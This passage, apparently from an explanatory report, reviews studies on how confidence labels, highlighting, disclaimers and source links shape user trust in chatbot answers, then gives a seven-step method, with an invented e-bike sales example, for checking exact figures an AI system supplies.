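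A company may dislike that people who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less inclined to use it, at 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt.

### Labels, percentages and what "confidence" means

A product can also display confidence outside the text of the answer. In *When Should I Trust This*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such displays through interviews, a survey and a large experiment.

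The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

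Someone who reads "85%" as a 15% chance of error may look up an important answer, while someone who reads it as "already checked" probably won't. A display should therefore explain what its number measures, and several of the interviewees asked for this. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from.

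In the experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong dose, for example, started at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Participants saw one of six displays:

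- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- source icons
- source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or "Not many sources list these same instructions"

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. Displayed confidence and actual correctness therefore each made a difference of only about 0.15 points. Low confidence lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, as one would expect when the confidence is random.

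The type of display made even less difference. Plain labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did, but Warren and colleagues found that displays often did no better than no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared. Trust rose by about 0.45 of a point if the answer was right and fell by about 1.4 points if it was wrong.

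Unsurprisingly, a confidence label stops mattering once people know the correct answer, but users often never learn it. The stated confidence did still affect trust, which fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, much as it does for human speakers who are confident and wrong.

The experiment measured people's opinions of a screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer, which may partly explain the small effects. The results also can't show whether any display would help people reject wrong answers while keeping right ones.

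### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a display that marks the doubtful parts could be more useful than a single figure. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared displays of uncertainty at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. A third saw words shaded red, with darker red for words with lower token probabilities.

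| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps the parts not shaded red looked safe to trust.

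The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and they also ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. They were also less confident in their own answers, so a display can make people less sure without making them check more. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's estimates were too confident to help much.

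Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, found that highlighting had the opposite effect. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came plain, with doubtful words highlighted, with a disclaimer ("Remember to verify this information..."), or as reasoning without a conclusion. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

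| Advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting made people reject 18 points more of the wrong advice but also 14 points more of the right advice. Only the first increase was statistically significant, yet final scores were no better than with plain advice. People also took longer to read the highlighted advice and rated the AI as less accurate and less helpful.

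The disclaimer did best, improving both figures. That is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the evidence is thin. The gain in the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of a dozen such comparisons. The disclaimer didn't clearly help on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues expect people to ignore a disclaimer once they have seen it often enough.

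Overall, none of the displays made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. On the logic questions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right choice.

### How users check, and whether sources help

People rarely use an AI's stated confidence to check its answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, people most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and reading what other people had written. They were least likely to ask the AI how confident it was or to compare several chatbots.

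About 95% of respondents said they sometimes checked answers, but only 14 out of 1,000 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The main reasons for checking were to confirm the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%). Respondents were more likely to call it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%) or legal matters (77%) than about everyday questions such as recipes (59%). These figures are self-reported, and people may check less than they say.

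In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people use sources. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions with replies from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of people could answer correctly unaided, so wrong answers often looked more plausible than right ones. The last column shows estimated accuracy if people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 80% of the time.

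| Reply | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 69% |

Sources led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while explanations led them to accept more of both. Explanations can still help overall if the AI is usually right, and in the last column, combining them with sources does best. But someone who accepted every answer from such a chatbot would score 80%, so these users would have rejected far too many answers.

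Adding links to a bare answer made people spend about 11 seconds longer on each question when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, probably because some people noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it. People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question as people who didn't (2.1 minutes against 1.1). When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain all of the difference.

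Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 used the links on all four questions that had them. Yet sources raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong, and some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but irrelevant or invented sources could give the same reassurance.

Contradictions in an explanation also helped people spot errors. In one case, the chatbot said more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations contained contradictions, all for wrong answers, so Kim and colleagues couldn't measure how often a contradiction would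 make people reject a right answer. A product could point out contradictions automatically, but this would need testing.

Designers can make sources easier to use by showing the relevant passage beside the claim, as some of Warren's interviewees wanted. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test in which people rated the factual accuracy of statements. Showing them the evidence an AI had found, without its verdict, improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Displays that led to more overreliance improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

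Making an answer faster to check doesn't always improve the check. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting the facts behind an answer cut checking time by nearly 25% but made users more likely to accept the answer. Visiting more pages may not help either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who did so were no more accurate. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first and judged other sources by whether those sources agreed with it.

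### Answering before the AI does

If the first answer people see shapes their later checks, a product could ask for their own answer before showing one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, before chatbots were common. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested what to replace. One design showed the suggestion only after people had given their own answer, another when they clicked a button, and a third after a 30-second wait. Two other designs showed it immediately.

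| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to answer, click or wait, but they did no better overall. Judging from the averages, they found the ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately, and this loss nearly cancelled out the gain. People also found these designs more complex. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a short wait.

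Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they still made poor use of it. On the logic questions, their accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after they saw the advice. It would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

Leaving out the AI's conclusion requires people to think harder, and many don't bother. On the bean-counting task, people had to do the last calculation themselves to get the AI's estimate. The share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

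Results for professional decisions are no better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Choosing a display

How much a display of confidence helps users depends on how well the underlying estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 25. If the product marks 25 answers as doubtful and 15 of those are wrong, a user who checks them will find 15 of the 20 errors. If it marks 25 at random, the user will find about five. If it shows "95%" on every answer, the user can't tell which to check and may decide not to check any.

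An overconfident display will tend to make users overconfident, because people take on the confidence they see. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Their confidence differed by only about 0.14 points depending on whether the AI's advice was right.

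A team should first check whether its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones on the kinds of questions its users ask. If they do, the best-supported choice is to express doubt in the first person (such as "I'm not sure") in low-scoring answers and add links to sources. If they don't, links and quoted evidence are safer because they don't depend on those scores. Either way, the team should test the display with its own users, at the product's real error rate, and count the right answers users reject as well as the wrong ones.

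| Display | Evidence | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Accuracy up nine points when the AI was wrong half the time | Users less inclined to use the product | Puts people off right answers if it appears too often |
| Impersonal doubt | Smaller gains, possibly chance | Rejects many right answers | Users blame the question, not the AI |
| Label or percentage | Small effects on opinion; one percentage display brought no gain in accuracy | Little time | Users take "confident" to mean "checked" |
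| Highlighted words | No gain in accuracy in two experiments | More reading time, lower opinion of the AI | Users accept more of everything, or less of everything |
| Disclaimer | Better use of advice on one task out of two | Almost none | Users stop noticing it |
| Explanation | More right and more wrong answers accepted | Little extra time | A fluent case for a wrong answer |
| Links to sources | More right and fewer wrong answers accepted | 11 to 30 seconds per question; a minute more for those who open a link | Most users never open them but feel reassured |
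| Answering first, or a delay | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, no overall gain | More time and effort | Users ignore good advice |
| Any display of badly calibrated confidence | Users' confidence follows the display | Trust falls further when a "confident" answer proves wrong | Errors marked "high confidence" escape checking |

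## How to check an exact figure given by an AI system

The best way to check an exact figure from a chatbot is to open the cited source and see whether it contains the figure and measures what the user wants to know. In recent audits, many cited sources were real but did not fully support the claim. Asking the same chatbot again, or asking a second one, is quicker but misses errors that the first chatbot repeats or that both make.

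The seven steps below use an invented example. A bicycle shop owner sold 100 e-bikes last year and is deciding how many to order this year. A chatbot tells her the national e-bike market grew 17.3% last year, so she plans to order 117.

### 1. Decide whether the figure matters

A figure matters if a different value would change what the user does. If demand is really growing by about 8%, the owner would order nine bikes too many. Having to discount each by €200 would cost her €1,800.

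A check is worth its cost when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the figure is wrong enough to matter, r is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss the user then avoids, and c is the cost of checking. If the check takes €20 of the owner's time and catches 80% of errors, it pays whenever p is above 20/(0.8 × 1,800), or about 1.4%. Few chatbot answers are reliable enough to skip it.

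If she only wants the figure for a customer newsletter, where a mistake would cost her about €100, the same check is worth its €20 cost only if p is above 25%. If the chatbot states 90% confidence and she believes it, she expects the check to save her 0.1 × 0.8 × €100 = €8, so she doesn't check. But if the chatbot is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the check would save €32 on average, €12 more than it costs. Across 100 such figures, believing the chatbot would leave her €1,200 worse off on average than checking them all. Overconfidence does less harm when she is ordering bikes, because even a 10% chance of error is enough to make her check.

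In practice, all of these inputs are guesses. A user who keeps a record of past checks on similar questions will get a better estimate of p from that record than from the chatbot's stated confidence.

### 2. Ask where the figure comes from

The user should ask for the source's publisher, title and date, the page or table, and a link. In the example, the chatbot names and links to the annual report of an association of e-bike manufacturers.

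Some answers fail at this step because they give no working link to a source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists at 22 public broadcasters rate 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Gemini gave no link to a specific source in 42% of its answers. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave some links to pages that did not exist.

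A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, in which an automated audit could not trace 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models. The new audit no longer treats an unanswered database query as evidence that a work doesn't exist. If a link is dead, the user can search for the title. If that fails too, the figure is unsupported, but it may still be right.

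### 3. Open the source

This step has the best evidence, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes an audit of 4,649 citations that three AI models gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. All the cited works existed. An AI grader judged that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% were the wrong paper. A second grader put the share of wrong papers at 11%. Full support is probably rarer for unsolved research questions than for a simple statistic.

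In the EBU study, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, such as a claim that the cited source did not support. The rate was 72% for Gemini and between 15% and 24% for the other three assistants. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the numbers in its answer appeared in neither cited source.

These figures may not apply to current chatbots. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's content where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions. The raters worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how chatbots use their work.

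A figure can also be real but wrongly cited. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an AI research system stated that public pension reserve funds put about 9% of their portfolios into infrastructure, and cited an OECD survey. The survey did not support the figure, which had come from other documents the system had read. A user who can't find a figure in the cited source should therefore look for it elsewhere before rejecting it.

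The shop owner finds that the association's report exists but doesn't contain "17.3%". It does have a table of sales:

| | Year before last | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sales | €1.10 billion | €1.29 billion |
| Bikes sold | 480,000 | 520,000 |

### 4. Match the definition, unit, place and date

The report covers the right country and year, but "the market" could mean the money spent or the number of bikes sold. The owner needs the number sold, because she is deciding how many bikes to order.

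A mismatch between a figure and the claim it is used to support is easy to miss because the figure itself may be genuine. For the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, researchers asked whether the Labour Party's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030, and ChatGPT repeated the claim. The £300 came from an estimate of how much lower electricity bills would be in 2030 than in the summer of 2023 if the UK met its existing climate commitments, which were different from Labour's plans. The figure was also out of date.

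An AI system's answer may also be out of date or apply to a different place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that they sometimes presented old figures as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A figure that changes over time therefore needs a more careful check than one that doesn't.

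### 5. Recompute the figure

Growth is the new value minus the old one, divided by the old one. For spending, this is (1.29 − 1.10)/1.10 = 17.3%, which is the chatbot's figure. For the number of bikes sold, it is (520,000 − 480,000)/480,000 = 8.3%. Spending grew faster because the average price also rose by about 8%.

Rounding also limits how exact the answer can be. The €1.10 billion could be from €1.095 to €1.105 billion, and the €1.29 billion from €1.285 to €1.295 billion, so spending grew by between 16.3% and 18.3%. If the association rounded the number of bikes to the nearest 10,000, the number sold grew by between 6.2% and 10.5%.

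You don't need a trial to justify recomputing a figure, but recomputing only tests whether the figure follows from the source's numbers. If the association's counts are wrong, the growth rate will be wrong too.

### 6. Find an independent source

The owner now searches for what others have written about the association. She learns that its members make e-bikes, so it may have a reason to report strong growth. Five news articles also give the 17% figure, but all of them cite the association's report, so they count as one source. The national statistics office, which collects its own data, reports that the number of e-bikes sold rose by about 7%.

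Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about its source, a habit researchers observed in professional fact checkers. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a randomised trial across an urban school district, in which students who learned lateral reading became significantly better at judging online content. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) taught it in an online college nutrition course and found that students read laterally more often afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

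*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a larger and less encouraging trial, with 2,666 German adults. Some learned lateral reading, and some learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both groups got slightly better at telling good information from bad, though not all of the improvements were statistically significant. Two weeks later, neither group was clearly better than people who had learned neither method.

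These trials tested how well people learn and keep up the habit with websites and news, not with exact figures from chatbots. The argument for using an independent source relies more on logic than on these trials, because a second measurement can reveal an error that a copy of the first would repeat.

### 7. Restate the figure

The last step is to write the figure with only the digits the source supports. The owner might write, "The manufacturers' association estimates that spending on e-bikes rose about 17% last year, and the number sold by roughly 6% to 11%." She orders 108 bikes instead of 117.

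Judging from the experiments by Nguyen and van der Bles, rounding a figure or giving a range has little downside. If no source gives the figure, the user could ask the model for a range, but will probably need to widen it.

### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question can expose a guess, but not an error that the model makes every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses results from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who had OpenAI models answer very hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. For the newsletter, someone who took 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right would expect a check to save at most €16, and would skip it. At the real error rate, the check would save about €38 on average. In a small test of a newer model, Claude Opus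 4.7, on 48 of the questions, consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time.

Larger models may not solve this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Too Consistent to Detect*) sampled open models 15 times per question and separated errors that varied from those that came up every time. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the constant ones.

Rewording the question is a better test than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of them, so some of its apparent certainty came from the order of the options.

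### Asking a second model

A second model is a limited check on a figure, because models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

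Checking a figure with more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though their wrong answers may have differed.

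Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. Both will accept the same 0.5% of false claims if their errors are unrelated, and the same 5% if the second model's errors are all among the first's. In tests of 15 open models, the correlation averaged about 0.25 for text answers. At that correlation, both models would accept the same 2.1% of false claims, about four times what a user who assumes unrelated errors would expect.

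Checking the figure with a second model from a different family is little better than using one from the same family. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 with one method), but both models in a pair accepted the same false claim nearly as often.

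Shared errors matter most on hard questions. Suppose two models each get half of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 25 and give the same wrong answer on about 8, so about 25% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they will both be right on about 31 and agree on a wrong answer on about 19, so about 38% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If each model is right 80% of the time, the same change raises that figure from 2% to about 7%. Agreement still makes an answer more likely to be right, but by less than it would if the models' errors were unrelated.

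Some evidence is more favourable to second opinions. Tan and colleagues found that, on questions where one open model made the same error every time, a larger model from another family consistently made that error only 9.6% of the time. Both models are old, and this figure leaves out errors the larger model made only on some attempts.

Two models are unlikely to give the same wrong decimal by chance, as they might with a multiple-choice answer. If both give 17.3%, the figure probably comes from a shared source. It is then less likely to be made up, but it would still be the growth in spending, when the shop owner needed the growth in bikes.

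Anyone who does ask a second model should leave the figure out of the question. TechRound describes a test in which the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot about a UK tax-free savings account and deliberately gave the yearly allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. Neither corrected the figure.

A better use of a second model is to give it the source and ask whether the source supports the claim. In all three runs of a test from *ScientistCrew* (2026), an AI auditor caught every citation that the researchers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper and flagged no correct ones. But the researchers left the numbers unchanged, so the test doesn't show how well the auditor would catch a wrong figure.

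### Signs of a bad figure

An exact figure is suspect if its source gives only a range. If an association's report says the market grew "between 15% and 20%", the report doesn't support a figure of 17.3%, and the user should quote the range instead.

Another sign is more digits than the measurement allows. To support 17.3% rather than 17.2% or 17.4%, both yearly totals would have to be right to within about 0.02%, or roughly €250,000 in more than a billion. An association that relies on estimates from its members is unlikely to be that accurate. If it misses the same shops every year, the errors can cancel out and the growth rate may be more accurate than the totals, but the user would need evidence of this. Many digits are not a concern in an official vote count.

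A number that changes when the user rewords the question is also doubtful. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) gives examples of conversations in which a model answered wrongly at first and then kept revising or reversing its answer. In one, it named the wrong musical, briefly mentioned the right one and then went back to its first answer. The latest answer is not always the right one. The user should also check that both questions meant the same thing before treating the change as an error. A chatbot that answers "17.3%" when asked about the e-bike market and "8.3%" when asked about e-bikes sold would be right both times.
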